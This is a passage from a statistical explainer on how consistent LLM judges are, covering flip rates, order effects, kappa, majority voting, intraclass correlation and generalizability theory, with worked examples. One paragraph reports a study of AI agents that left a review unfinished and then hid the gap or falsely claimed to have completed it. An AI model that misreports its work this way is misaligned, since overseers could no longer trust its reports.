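Yagubyan's flip rates averaged 13.6% but varied widely between questions. The median question had a flip rate of 4% for GPT-4o-mini and 6% for GPT-4.1-mini, but each judge exceeded 20% on 8 of the 29 questions. Coding questions were among the least stable, with average flip rates of 39% and 22%, while both judges stayed below 5% on knowledge and roleplay. The highest rate was 56%, on a reasoning question. Yagubyan calls this worse than an even split, but a flip rate can exceed 50% only if there are more than two verdicts. On that question, "tie" was the most common verdict, at 44%, and the other runs were divided between the two answers.

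The answer order was random, so these rates include order effects, and the temperature test may have the same problem. At temperature 0, GPT-4.1-mini still changed its verdict on 7 questions, with a flip rate of 50% on one of them. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to the servers. But if the order was still random in that test, a judge with no run noise that always picked the first answer would also have a flip rate of about 50%.

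The study also cannot isolate a preference for the first answer. GPT-4o-mini's majority verdict was "A" on 21 of the 29 questions, which Yagubyan interprets as such a preference. But GPT-4o-mini had written response A every time, so it may have been favouring its own work, as Yagubyan acknowledges.

The wording test has a similar weakness because only one of its two prompts asked the judge to think step by step. The changed majorities may therefore reflect a different way of judging as well as different wording. Yagubyan also reports intraclass correlations of 0.58 and 0.77 for the two judges' numeric scores.

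Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three open models three times each at a temperature of 0.6. Alpha was far below 0.8 in most cases.

| Judge | Alpha on summary labels | Alpha on MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.79 | 0.56 |

Consistency also depended on which quality was being judged. On a third benchmark, which uses ratings from 1 to 5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3 were consistent when rating coherence but inconsistent when rating fluency. Adding worked examples, step-by-step reasoning or both to the prompt made little difference, changing alpha on the summary labels by less than 0.02.

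Norman and colleagues obtained much higher figures. They ran 17 of their 21 judges three to five times on each item at temperature 0, and alpha on MT-Bench ranged from 0.89 to 0.99 and averaged 0.94. At an alpha of 0.94, two runs disagree on roughly 3% or 4% of items. Norman and colleagues used a lower temperature than Haldar and Hockenmaier, suppressed the models' reasoning where they could, and judged the full set of comparisons, whereas Haldar and Hockenmaier kept only the 761 that had at least two human ratings. Because the methods differed, the higher figures don't show that judges improved this much between the two studies.

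A clearly defined task can also make a judge consistent. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether AI agents that had left a review incomplete admitted it, didn't mention it, or claimed to have finished. It judged each of 774 cases eight times. All eight verdicts agreed in 91.1% of cases, and the average flip rate was 2.3%. Most disagreements were between not mentioning the gap and claiming to have finished. They hardly affected the paper's main result, which depends on whether the agent admitted the gap.

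### High self-agreement beside order effects

Eight of the 17 judges that Norman and colleagues ran repeatedly had an alpha above 0.95 on MT-Bench. The most consistent, Qwen 3 8B, had an alpha of 0.992 but reversed 18.9% of its verdicts when the answers swapped places. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an alpha of 0.988 and reversed 12.2%. Two runs of either judge disagreed on less than about 1% of items, so variation between runs explains almost none of these reversals. Gemini 3.1 Pro was nearly as consistent, with an alpha of 0.977, but reversed only 3.5% of its verdicts.

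Norman and colleagues also report a position bias of 0.192 for Qwen and 0.125 for Flash, which they define as the distance between the first answer's win rate and one half. These figures are hard to reconcile with the order flip rates. When a judge sees every pair in both orders, a consistent verdict gives each position one win, and only a reversal can give one position both wins. If 18.9% of Qwen's verdicts reverse, the first answer's win rate can be at most 0.5 + 0.189 / 2, a bias of 0.095. The reported 0.192 is about twice that. It would make sense if it were the gap between the two positions' win rates, or if ties pulled the win rate away from one half. Neither explanation would change the order flip rates.

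Order effects often grow on harder items. On JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, the average order flip rate was 17.3%, compared with 9.9% on MT-Bench. Llama 3.3 70B's rate rose from 7.7% on MT-Bench to 25.3% on JudgeBench, while the rates for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell to about 2% each.

### A gap too large for chance

Norman and colleagues also compared judges with human labels. On MT-Bench, exact match (the share of verdicts that equal the human label) was 34 to 41 percentage points higher than kappa for every judge. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, but this is probably only part of the explanation, given the formula for kappa.

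Their top judge on MT-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had an exact match of 0.849 and a kappa of 0.511. If both came from the same items, chance agreement would be

pₑ = (pₒ − κ) / (1 − κ) = (0.849 − 0.511) / (1 − 0.511) = 0.69

With only two labels, chance agreement is 0.69 when both raters use one of them about 81% of the time. Norman and colleagues describe MT-Bench's three labels (A, B and tie) as balanced and put chance agreement at about one third. With that value, an observed agreement of 0.849 would give a kappa of 0.77.

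Ties probably explain part of the 34-point gap between Gemini's exact match and its kappa. Norman and colleagues say they left items that people labelled as ties out of exact match, but they don't say whether they did the same for kappa. If kappa includes those items and chance agreement is one third, a kappa of 0.511 corresponds to 67% agreement, which is close to an older result on the same benchmark. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* found that GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time with ties included and 85% without them. Under these assumptions, dropping the ties accounts for about 17 points of Gemini's gap, and kappa's correction for chance accounts for the other 16 or so.

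The same check is useful wherever a paper reports both figures. For human raters on MT-Bench, Haldar and Hockenmaier report an accuracy of 0.827 and an alpha of 0.478, and they too attribute the difference to chance. If chance explained all of it, chance agreement would be 0.67. But the two figures measure different things. Their accuracy compares raters with the majority human vote, while their alpha compares raters with one another and counts some disagreements as worse than others.

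### Majority voting over runs

Running the judge several times and keeping the most common verdict reduces run noise. If a judge gives its usual verdict with probability q and the runs are independent, the chance that a majority of three votes matches the usual verdict is q³ + 3q²(1 − q). The table also gives the result for larger numbers of votes.

| Votes | q = 90% | q = 80% | q = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
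| 1 | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| 3 | 97% | 90% | 65% |
| 5 | 99% | 94% | 68% |
| 11 | Over 99.9% | 99% | 75% |

Majority voting needs few votes on items where the judge is fairly consistent and many on close calls. If the judge gives its usual verdict on an item 60% of the time, it takes about 65 votes for the majority to match that verdict 95% of the time.

As more votes are taken per item, close calls soon account for almost all of the remaining noise. Suppose a judge gives its usual verdict 98% of the time on each of 80 clear items and 60% of the time on each of 20 close calls. A single run departs from the usual verdict on 9.6 items on average, 8 of them close calls. With a majority vote of 11 runs per item, the average falls to 4.9 items, essentially all of them close calls.

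Real judges show much the same pattern. In Ayyagari's main experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its verdict at least once on one in eight comparisons, and on those, two runs disagreed 39.6% of the time. Only about a quarter of these unstable comparisons split 1–9 across the ten runs, and half split 3–7 or more evenly. The other three judges split about as evenly on their unstable comparisons and differed mainly in how many they had.

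Yagubyan measured the effect of voting by drawing smaller sets of votes from the 50 runs and checking how often their majority matched the majority of all 50. One vote matched 86.6% of the time, three votes about 90%, and 11 votes 95%. On the 14 stable questions, three votes were enough for 95%. On the other 15 questions, it took 15 votes to reach 90%, and even 50 did not reach 95%. For the closest questions, even the majority of all 50 runs is doubtful, because a judge with no preference would often split 27 to 23, and a second set of 50 might well produce the opposite majority.

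Yagubyan suggests a quick screen of 5 to 10 runs on every item, followed by 20 to 50 on the ambiguous ones. This makes sense when each verdict matters individually. When the verdicts feed into a win rate, however, majority voting can exaggerate a slight preference. If a judge prefers system X in 60% of runs on every item, single runs give X a win rate of about 60%, but majorities of 11 votes give it 75%. Recording the share of votes for X on each item avoids this and still reduces the noise.

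Adding votes makes the majority verdict more likely to match the one the judge usually gives, which may be wrong. Yagubyan counts minority verdicts as "incorrect", but the study had no human labels for these questions, so the curve measures only how quickly the majority settles on the judge's usual verdict. If a judge prefers the worse answer 80% of the time, a single run is right 20% of the time, and a majority of 11 votes is right about 1% of the time.

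*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* measured how far repeated votes share their errors, using a correlation that is 0 when votes on the same item err independently and 1 when they are always right or wrong together. On LLMBar, a set of deliberately tricky comparisons, the correlation was between 0.94 and 0.97 for Qwen 3 judges and between 0.66 and 0.71 for MiniMax judges. The smallest Qwen judge was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

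Voting can still improve accuracy when a judge's repeated verdicts vary but are usually right, as it did on Haldar and Hockenmaier's summary labels. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) also found that each extra vote helped less, and concluded that voting mainly reduces sampling noise.

Collecting more verdicts on a comparison between two systems runs into the same limit. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* estimated how many verdicts each judge needed to settle on the system people preferred, using 23 pairs for which that preference was clear. Haiku and Flash-Lite needed only 25 verdicts on 22 of the pairs, while individual human votes took 50 or more on eight pairs. But GPT-6 Luna failed to settle on the human choice for 16 pairs at any sample size tested, because its win rate for the system people preferred was below one half or too close to it.

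## Intraclass correlation for numeric scores

A judge that scores answers from 1 to 10 may give the same answer a 7 on one run and an 8 on the next. Whether that matters depends on how far apart the answers are. If their scores range from 2 to 10, a one-point change hardly disturbs the order. If they all lie between 7 and 8, it can reverse it. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) puts the two amounts into one ratio:

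ICC = variance between items / (variance between items + variance within items)

The variance between items measures how much their long-run average scores differ, and the variance within items measures how much an item's score changes from run to run. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is 1 if the judge always gives the same item the same score, and near 0 if scores from two runs on the same item differ as much as scores on different items.

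### A worked example

Suppose a judge scores five answers three times each.

| Answer | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 7.67 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 6.33 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9.00 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 5.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7.33 | 0.33 |

The variance within items is the average of the last column, 0.40. The five averages have a variance of 2.24, but part of that is noise, because each average comes from only three runs. Subtracting 0.40 / 3 = 0.13 leaves 2.11 as the variance between items, so the ICC is 2.11 / (2.11 + 0.40) = 0.84.

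Statistical software usually works with mean squares. The between-item mean square, B, is the variance of the averages times the number of runs k, here 3 × 2.24 = 6.73. The within-item mean square, W, is 0.40. The same ICC is then

(B − W) / (B + (k − 1)W) = (6.73 − 0.40) / (6.73 + 0.80) = 0.84

If W exceeds B, the estimate is negative. The true ratio can't be negative, so Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, attribute a negative estimate to chance, and it is most likely to occur when there are few items.

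### Single scores and averages

An ICC of 0.84 describes one run. If the evaluation averages three runs per answer, the noise variance falls to 0.13 and the ICC rises to 2.11 / (2.11 + 0.13) = 0.94. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the same result directly from the single-run figure ρ:

ρₖ = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) = (3 × 0.84) / (1 + 2 × 0.84) = 0.94

The formula assumes that errors are independent across runs. It works whenever the added measurements are of the same kind as the existing ones. For example, Stanford AIMS Lab uses it to show that doubling the length of a 50-item benchmark with a reliability of 0.80 would raise the reliability to 0.89.

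Developers should report the ICC that matches how the evaluation uses the judge. A developer who ran the judge three times in the repeat study but will run it once on the leaderboard should report the single-run ICC, 0.84. *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025) reports both single-run and averaged ICCs for judges that scored 18 simulated counselling sessions three times each. GPT-5.5 had an ICC of 0.85 for one run and 0.94 for the average of three.

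In the same study, the ICC was only 0.20 for a single human expert but 0.79 for the average of 15 experts. As the paper notes, 0.79 does not describe the averages it used. Only 8 to 10 experts rated each session, and the Spearman-Brown formula gives 0.67 to 0.71 for panels of that size. The gap between 0.20 and GPT-5.5's 0.85 also does not show that the model is a better rater than an expert, because 0.20 measures agreement between different people and 0.85 measures the model's agreement with itself.

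### Choosing a form

*Intraclass correlations* (Shrout and Fleiss, 1979) describes six forms of the ICC, and McGraw and Wong extended the list to ten in 1996. For judge studies, the choice is mostly among three formulas. In these formulas, n is the number of items and k is the number of scores per item. Each column holds one judge's scores. J is n times the variance of the column averages, and E is the mean square that remains after removing the differences between items and between columns.

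| Form | Formula for a single score | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| One-way: ICC(1), also written ICC(1,1) | (B − W) / (B + (k − 1)W) | Repeat runs of one judge |
| Two-way, absolute agreement: ICC(A,1) or ICC(2,1) | (B − E) / (B + (k − 1)E + (k/n)(J − E)) | Several judges whose scores must match |
| Two-way, consistency: ICC(C,1) or ICC(3,1) | (B − E) / (B + (k − 1)E) | Several judges who only need to space the items alike |

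The Spearman-Brown formula converts each of them into the figure for an average of k scores.

The one-way form is the right one for repeat runs because their numbering is arbitrary. Run 1 on the first answer has no special link to run 1 on the second, so the developer could shuffle the three scores in any row without losing information. Such a shuffle changes the two-way ICCs but not the one-way ICC. In the example, sorting each row from lowest to highest raises the consistency ICC from 0.85 to 0.92, because the formula removes the differences between the sorted columns as if they came from three judges of unequal leniency. *Establishing reliable neural health measures in adult cochlear implant users* used the one-way form for a similar reason, since each participant had their own schedule and the sessions were therefore not common occasions across the group.

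This choice is not standard advice. Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, recommend a two-way form with absolute agreement for all test-retest studies because, they argue, repeated measurements are not a random sample. That reasoning fits patients, who may tire or improve between tests, but it fits less well when the judge receives an identical stored answer in separate calls. Qin, Nelson and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing test–retest reliability of patient-reported outcome measures using intraclass correlation coefficients*, note that specialists have not reached a consensus.

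The one-way form is misleading if something shifts all the scores in a column together, as may happen if the developer makes every first run before a change in the service and every second run after it. Liljequist and colleagues suggest computing all three forms to check for this. If they nearly agree, there is no sign of a shift, and the one-way form is safe. If consistency is clearly higher than absolute agreement, the columns differ, and they advise reporting both two-way figures. In the example, the three forms give 0.841, 0.841 and 0.847, and an F-test shows no significant difference between columns (F = J / E = 1.22, p = 0.35).

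A panel of different judges needs a two-way ICC, because each column holds one judge's scores. Suppose the three columns in the example came from three judges, and the third judge was two points harsher, giving 5, 4, 7, 2 and 6. The consistency ICC would still be 0.85, because subtracting a constant does not change the differences between a judge's scores. The absolute-agreement ICC would fall to 0.48.

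Consistency is enough if every judge scores every answer, since a harsh judge then lowers all systems' scores equally. Absolute agreement is the right measure if each answer goes to one judge drawn from the panel, because a system could lose points by getting the harsh judge more often. The office benchmark run by Artificial Analysis assigns judges this way. Absolute agreement is also the right measure if an answer has to reach a fixed pass mark.

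Consistency and absolute-agreement ICCs can differ widely. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2026) compared four LLM judges with clinical experts on replies to 1,000 mental-health conversations. The study averaged each model's scores before calculating the ICC, which therefore measures agreement about the nine models' average scores. On empathy, GPT-4o had a consistency ICC of 0.84 but an absolute-agreement ICC of 0.29, because it ranked the models much as the experts did but scored them 0.82 points higher on a five-point scale. On informativeness, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores were only 0.10 points below the experts', and both ICCs were 0.92.

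Researchers also disagree about whether the judges in a panel are "fixed" (the only ones of interest) or a sample from a larger group. Koo and Li's guide uses the same formula either way and changes only the scope of the conclusion. Ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark argue in *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability* that raters should seldom if ever count as fixed. Their argument applies even to a leaderboard with three named judges, because providers withdraw old models and the operator will eventually want to know how much the scores would change if a judge were replaced.

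### Why similar answers lower the ICC

Answers 3 and 4 in the example have the highest and lowest averages. Without them, the variance within items is 0.33, slightly less than before, so the judge is no noisier. But the variance between items falls from 2.11 to 0.37, and the ICC drops from 0.84 to 0.37 / (0.37 + 0.33) = 0.53. Psychometricians call this effect range restriction.

An ICC therefore depends on both the judge and the set of items, and a reader cannot tell from the number alone whether a low value comes from an erratic judge or from similar answers. Reporting the within-item standard deviation as well solves this problem. It is the square root of W, expressed in the units of the grading scale, and it barely changes when the extreme answers are removed, from 0.63 points for all five answers to 0.58 for the remaining three.

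The repeatability coefficient is 2.77 times the within-item standard deviation. If the noise is roughly normal, two runs on the same answer should differ by less than this about 95% of the time. In the example, the coefficient is 1.75 points, and 14 of the 15 pairs of runs differ by less than that.

The ICC is also a poor basis for deciding how many runs to average. Under the Spearman-Brown formula, reaching an ICC of 0.9 takes two runs with all five answers but nine with the three similar ones, although the judge is the same. Setting a target for the noise in points avoids this problem. The noise in an average of k runs is the within-item standard deviation divided by √k, so reducing it to 0.3 points takes five runs with all five answers and four with the three similar ones.

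The standard deviation isn't enough by itself either. A judge that gives every answer a 7 has a within-item standard deviation of zero and is useless. If a paper reports only the ICC and the overall standard deviation of single scores, a reader can recover the missing figure, which psychometricians call the standard error of measurement:

within-item standard deviation = overall standard deviation × √(1 − ICC)

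Rony and Tan (2025), in *Educational justice*, had six models from 2024 or earlier mark 26 student essays five times each, and reported both the ICC and the repeatability coefficient. GPT-4o mini was the most consistent on both measures, with an ICC of 0.78 and a repeatability coefficient of 8.5 marks. GPT-4o came second by ICC, at 0.75, but GPT-4 came second by repeatability coefficient, even though its ICC was only about 0.5.

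Averaging the per-item standard deviations obscures a few large changes more than averaging the variances and taking the square root, as in the example above. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) ran Claude Haiku 4.5 three times at temperature 0 and obtained an ICC of 0.977 and a mean per-item standard deviation of 0.09. Since 94% of the scores were identical on all three runs, the remaining 6% must have had an average standard deviation of about 1.5 points.

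Range restriction may also explain why three of the four judges in Badawi and colleagues' study had their lowest consistency ICC on safety, between 0.26 and 0.69. The paper suggests that the judges may lack the expertise to assess safety, but all four had their smallest squared error on it. The experts' average safety scores for the nine models ranged only from 4.46 to 4.96, compared with 3.07 to 4.51 for guidance, so there was little difference between models for a judge to detect. The judges may still be poor at recognising unsafe replies, but testing that would require more unsafe replies.

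Koo and Li advise using at least 30 varied items, but the variety should not be artificial. Adding a few absurdly bad answers will raise the ICC without improving the judge.

### Intervals for the ICC

The usual interval for the one-way ICC starts from the ratio F = B / W, which is 16.8 in the example. With n = 5 and k = 3, the steps are:

1. Divide F by the 97.5th percentile of the F distribution with n − 1 = 4 and n(k − 1) = 10 degrees of freedom. This gives 16.8 / 4.47 = 3.77.
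2. Multiply F by the same percentile with the degrees of freedom reversed. This gives 16.8 × 8.84 = 149.
3. Put each result into (F − 1) / (F + k − 1).

The intraclass correlation of 0.84 has a 95% interval from 0.48 to 0.98. For the three similar answers, the correlation is 0.53 and the interval runs from −0.16 to 0.98, so chance could easily produce a drop of this size. Adding items narrows the interval far more than adding runs, as it does for the disagreement rate.

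This method assumes that both the noise and the differences between items are normally distributed. Judge scores often violate this assumption because they are whole numbers and tend to cluster near the top of the scale. A bootstrap over items, which keeps all the runs of an item together, does not require normality. For the five answers, it gives an interval from 0.30 to 0.92. This is lower than the first method's interval because resamples often repeat an answer, which reduces the spread between items. Five items are too few for either method. In the bootstrap, some resamples contain one answer five times and give an ICC of −0.5, or no value if that answer is number 3, whose scores never vary.

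Badawi and colleagues' sample of nine models is also small. When they bootstrapped over the models, the interval for Gemini 2.5 Flash on relevance ran from 0.01 to 0.77. Claude's consistency on empathy was 0.91, but its interval had a lower bound of 0.43.

### The trouble with fixed cut-offs

Koo and Li's guide describes an ICC below 0.5 as poor, 0.5 to 0.75 as moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 as good and above 0.9 as excellent. It applies these labels to the whole confidence interval, so the ICC in the worked example would be rated "poor to excellent", not "good". Many papers that cite the labels apply them to the estimate alone.

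Other conventions use different cutoffs. *Intra- and Interday Reliability of Spine Rasterstereography* uses a scale on which 0.75 or higher is excellent. Yagubyan, whose two judges had ICCs of 0.58 and 0.77, uses a cutoff of 0.60, and *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* requires a related coefficient to exceed 0.7.

No single cutoff can suit every purpose. Suppose single scores have an overall standard deviation of 2 points and an ICC of 0.9, the top of Koo and Li's "good" range. The within-item standard deviation is then 0.63 points, so an answer whose long-run average is half a point above the pass mark would fail on about one run in five. That is a serious problem if the judge decides whether a single answer reaches a customer. If the judge's scores are averaged over a thousand items, a much lower ICC may do no harm. Koo and Li say there are no standard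 values for acceptable reliability and that a low ICC can come from a lack of variety among the items.

### What changing the grading scale does

Whether the grading prompt asks for a score out of 5 or out of 100 can change the results. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six models score the same 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. All three scales allowed fractions. The last two columns compare the average human score with the average model score, and the error is a share of the scale's full range.

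| Scale | ICC among humans | ICC among models | ICC between humans and models | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.957 | 0.944 | 0.853 | 11.1% |
| 0–10 | 0.941 | 0.950 | 0.805 | 12.2% |
| 0–100 | 0.953 | 0.947 | 0.840 | 11.5% |

Li and colleagues recommend the 0–5 scale. The evidence that it beats 0–10 is fairly good. When they reran two of the judges at four temperatures, 0–5 agreed better with the human scores than 0–10 did in all eight comparisons, although all eight used the same human scores. The evidence that it beats 0–100 is weak, since 0–5 did better in only five of the eight comparisons, worse in two and the same in one. The best scale also varied between benchmarks, and on MT-Bench it was 0–10.

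The high figures among models come partly from pooling six very different benchmarks. On the 0–5 scale, the models' ICC was above 0.95 on three of them, including one on toxic language, but only 0.63 on MT-Bench and 0.57 on a benchmark of summaries. The humans' ICC was 0.90 and 0.93 on those two. Li and colleagues call this a "reliability illusion" and recommend reporting each benchmark separately.

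Part of the gap between humans and models may come from panel size. If these figures describe panel averages, as the paper's wording suggests, the human scores were averaged over 12 raters and the model scores over six. By the Spearman-Brown formula, a panel of six humans would have had an intraclass correlation of about 0.82 on MT-Bench, still well above the models' 0.63.

Range restriction also appears in the comparison between humans and models. On the 0–5 scale, the models' average error was smaller on MT-Bench (8.5% of the scale) than on the toxicity benchmark (13.0%), but the ICC was much lower (0.52 against 0.86). An error of a given size lowers the ICC more when the items have similar scores.

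Li and colleagues also compared each judge with itself across the three scales, after converting all scores to a range from 0 to 1. The average ICC was about 0.95 on the toxicity benchmark but 0.74 on MT-Bench, where the smallest judge, Mistral 7B, had only 0.48. Each change of scale also involved a new run at temperature 1, so these figures reflect both the scale and random variation between runs. Even so, scores from studies with different scales may not be interchangeable after a simple conversion.

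### Coefficients that need only one run

All the ICCs so far require repeated scores. Another family of coefficients, known as measures of internal consistency, needs only one run, which makes them tempting for a judge that works through a checklist. The best known is Cronbach's alpha. (It has nothing to do with Krippendorff's alpha.) For a checklist with K yes-or-no elements, it is the same as the Kuder-Richardson coefficient, KR-20:

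KR-20 = K / (K − 1) × (1 − sum of the element variances / variance of the total scores)

If a share p of the answers satisfy an element, the scores for that element have a variance of p(1 − p). If answers that satisfy one element tend to satisfy the others, the total scores spread out and the coefficient is high.

KR-20 therefore measures whether the elements tend to appear in the same answers, which may have little to do with the judge. Suppose a checklist has two elements and there are four answers: one contains both elements, one only the first, one only the second, and one neither. Each element has a variance of 0.25, so the element variances sum to 0.5. The totals are 2, 1, 1 and 0, which also have a variance of 0.5 (dividing by four). KR-20 is then 2 × (1 − 0.5 / 0.5) = 0, even if the judge gets every verdict right.

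Louis Zhu's *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) demonstrated the problem on a larger scale. Zhu built 210 short answers to 15 science questions, each with a ten-element checklist. Because Zhu chose which elements to put into each answer, the correct verdicts were known without human labelling. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the answers once at temperature 1. Of the verdicts in the 180 readable outputs, 4.72% were wrong. Almost all the errors were lenient, with Haiku accepting 10.4% of the absent elements and rejecting 0.1% of the present ones.

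KR-20 was 0.522 on Haiku's verdicts and 0.523 on the error-free labels, so a perfect judge would have scored almost the same as Haiku. A developer might still have replaced Haiku, because 0.52 is poor by the usual rules of thumb.

The two figures are close partly by luck, as Zhu points out. Random errors at the same rates would have lowered KR-20 to about 0.47, but Haiku's errors clustered in particular answers and questions, which kept KR-20 higher. With only 13 questions left in the data, the true difference could be as large as 0.07 in either direction.

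In a simulation, Zhu found that KR-20 depends heavily on how much the answers differ. Zhu held the error rate at 4.72% and varied how widely the answers differed in the share of elements they contained. KR-20 averaged 0.01 when all answers had the same expected share and 0.68 when the share varied from 10% to 90%. Judges with error rates of 10% and 20% could also get nearly the same coefficient (0.451 and 0.457) if the second judge scored a more varied set of answers.

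Internal consistency cannot isolate the judge because the data contain only one judge, one prompt and one run. The variance in the grid of verdicts can be split between answers, checklist elements and a remainder, but none of these parts comes from the judge alone. A stray error on one verdict goes into the remainder and lowers the coefficient. Leniency towards a whole answer inflates its score, which adds to the differences between answers and can raise the coefficient. Repeat runs solve part of this problem, since any difference between two runs on the same answer must come from the judge or its servers.

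Zhu found similar faults in two statistics that look like estimates of how often a judge makes the right pass-or-fail decision. With a pass mark of five elements, Haiku made the right decision for 92.8% of the answers. The dependability index, a ratio of squared distances from the pass mark, was 0.60 for Haiku and 0.54 for the error-free labels. Livingston-Lewis accuracy was 0.81 for Haiku and 0.78 for the error-free labels. Livingston-Lewis accuracy is lower than the real accuracy because it treats the ten elements as a sample from a longer list and counts variation in which elements are drawn as error.

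The practical advice is to also compute any such coefficient on correct labels, at least for a subset, and compare the two values. If they are about the same, the coefficient mostly describes the answers and the checklist. Zhu raises the same objection to the 0.7 cut-off used in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, which treats a lower value as evidence that the model is unfit to judge, although the coefficient also depends on how varied the scored samples are.

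### McDonald's omega over repeated runs

An earlier study took a coefficient from the same family and applied it to repeat runs. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024), in *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, had judges pick the best of five answers to each of 55 questions, 100 times each, and summarised the results with McDonald's omega. If the runs err independently, as they assumed, omega is

ω = (Σλᵢ)² / ((Σλᵢ)² + Σθᵢ)

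Here λᵢ is how strongly run i reflects the judgment that all the runs share, and θᵢ is the variance of that run's noise. Cronbach's alpha assumes that λᵢ is the same for every run, whereas omega lets it vary.

They mainly argued that fixing the random seed makes a judge repeat its verdict but doesn't make it reliable, because the repeated verdict is still a single draw that may be unusual. That was a useful correction to common practice, but omega is an awkward way to measure the problem. With equally reliable runs, omega reduces to the Spearman-Brown formula, so it measures the reliability of all 100 runs combined. If a single run had a reliability of only 0.10, omega would be 0.92. Most evaluations run the judge once or a few times, so the single-run reliability is the relevant figure for them. Omega also requires numeric scores, and the verdicts were letters from A to E assigned to the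 answers in random order, so any conversion to numbers is arbitrary. Krippendorff's alpha for unordered labels would avoid both problems.

Zhu objects that repeated runs under one prompt measure only sampling randomness. In a pilot with 20 answers, Haiku gave identical scores on two passes, so a repeat-run coefficient would have been 1.000 regardless of how many verdicts were wrong. Zhu proposes rewording the instructions and estimating how much noise the wording adds, using generalizability theory, which extends the ICC to several sources of noise. In simulations, this detected the effect of wording even for a judge that never varied under a fixed prompt. But three wordings were too few for a precise estimate. The estimated reliability averaged 0.87 and ranged from 0.67 to 0.99 in the middle 90% of simulated studies.

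## Separating several sources of judge noise

The one-way intraclass correlation lumps together everything that changes between runs. An evaluation with several judges and wordings needs a finer breakdown, because a developer who knows where the noise comes from can decide what to average over. Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, treats each score as a sum of effects:

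score = average + item + judge + wording + item×judge + item×wording + judge×wording + item×judge×wording + run

The judge effect is a judge's general leniency. The item×judge effect is what that judge adds or subtracts for a particular answer, on top of its general leniency. Suppose the average score is 6 and an answer is 1 point better than average. Suppose also that the judge is 0.5 points lenient in general, adds a further 0.8 for this answer, and scores 0.3 low on this run. If the wording has no effect, the score is 6 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.8 − 0.3 = 8.

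The theory assumes that the effects are independent, so their variances, called variance components, add up to the total variance of single scores.

### Estimating the components

In a crossed design, every judge grades every item under every wording. Take the panel from the previous section, in which three judges scored five answers once each and the third judge was two points harsher. The mean squares are B = 6.73 for items, J = 9.80 for judges and E = 0.38 for the remainder, which gives these components:

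- items: (B − E) / 3 = 2.12
- judges: (J − E) / 5 = 1.88
- remainder: E = 0.38

Differences in leniency therefore account for 43% of the variance. The rest combines differences in how individual judges respond to particular answers with random variation between runs. Stanford AIMS Lab explains that only repeated runs can separate the two.

Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, works through an example with simulated data. Three judges grade 120 short texts by language learners from 0 to 5, using four prompt wordings and five runs per wording, for a total of 7,200 scores.

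| Component | Meaning | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item | Real differences between answers | 1.089 | 67.5% |
| Judge | Leniency of each judge | 0.077 | 4.8% |
| Wording | Leniency under each wording | 0.053 | 3.3% |
| Item×judge | Judges rank the answers differently | 0.154 | 9.5% |
| Item×wording | Wordings change the order of the answers | 0.052 | 3.2% |
| Judge×wording | Wordings affect some judges' leniency more | 0.009 | 0.5% |
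| Item×judge×wording | Quirks of one judge under one wording | 0.072 | 4.5% |
| Run | Variation between identical calls | 0.108 | 6.7% |

With the judge and wording fixed, Krippendorff's alpha over the five runs was between 0.91 and 0.94. But identical repeats measure only the noise in the last row, and the largest source of error here is disagreement between judges about which answers are better.

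The judge component is hard to estimate from so few judges. Its 95% interval ran from 0.02 to 4.1, so the 0.077 in the table is little more than a guess. Extra wordings are easy to add, and Kishore recommends six to ten.

### Predicting the reliability of other designs

A decision study uses the components to predict how reliable the scores would be with other numbers of judges, wordings and runs. It divides each component by the number of judges, wordings or runs that the design averages over. With a judges, b wordings and c runs of each combination, the error in comparing two answers has the variance

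item×judge / a + item×wording / b + item×judge×wording / (ab) + run / (abc)

General leniency drops out, as it does in the consistency ICC. If the level of the score matters, the developer adds judge / a + wording / b + judge×wording / (ab).

The generalizability coefficient is the item variance divided by the sum of the item variance and the first kind of error. In Kishore's example, with one call per answer, it is 1.089 / (1.089 + 0.386) = 0.74. The dependability coefficient is the same ratio with the leniency terms added to the denominator.

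| Judges | Wordings | Runs | Calls per answer | Generalizability | Dependability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 12 | 0.93 | 0.90 |

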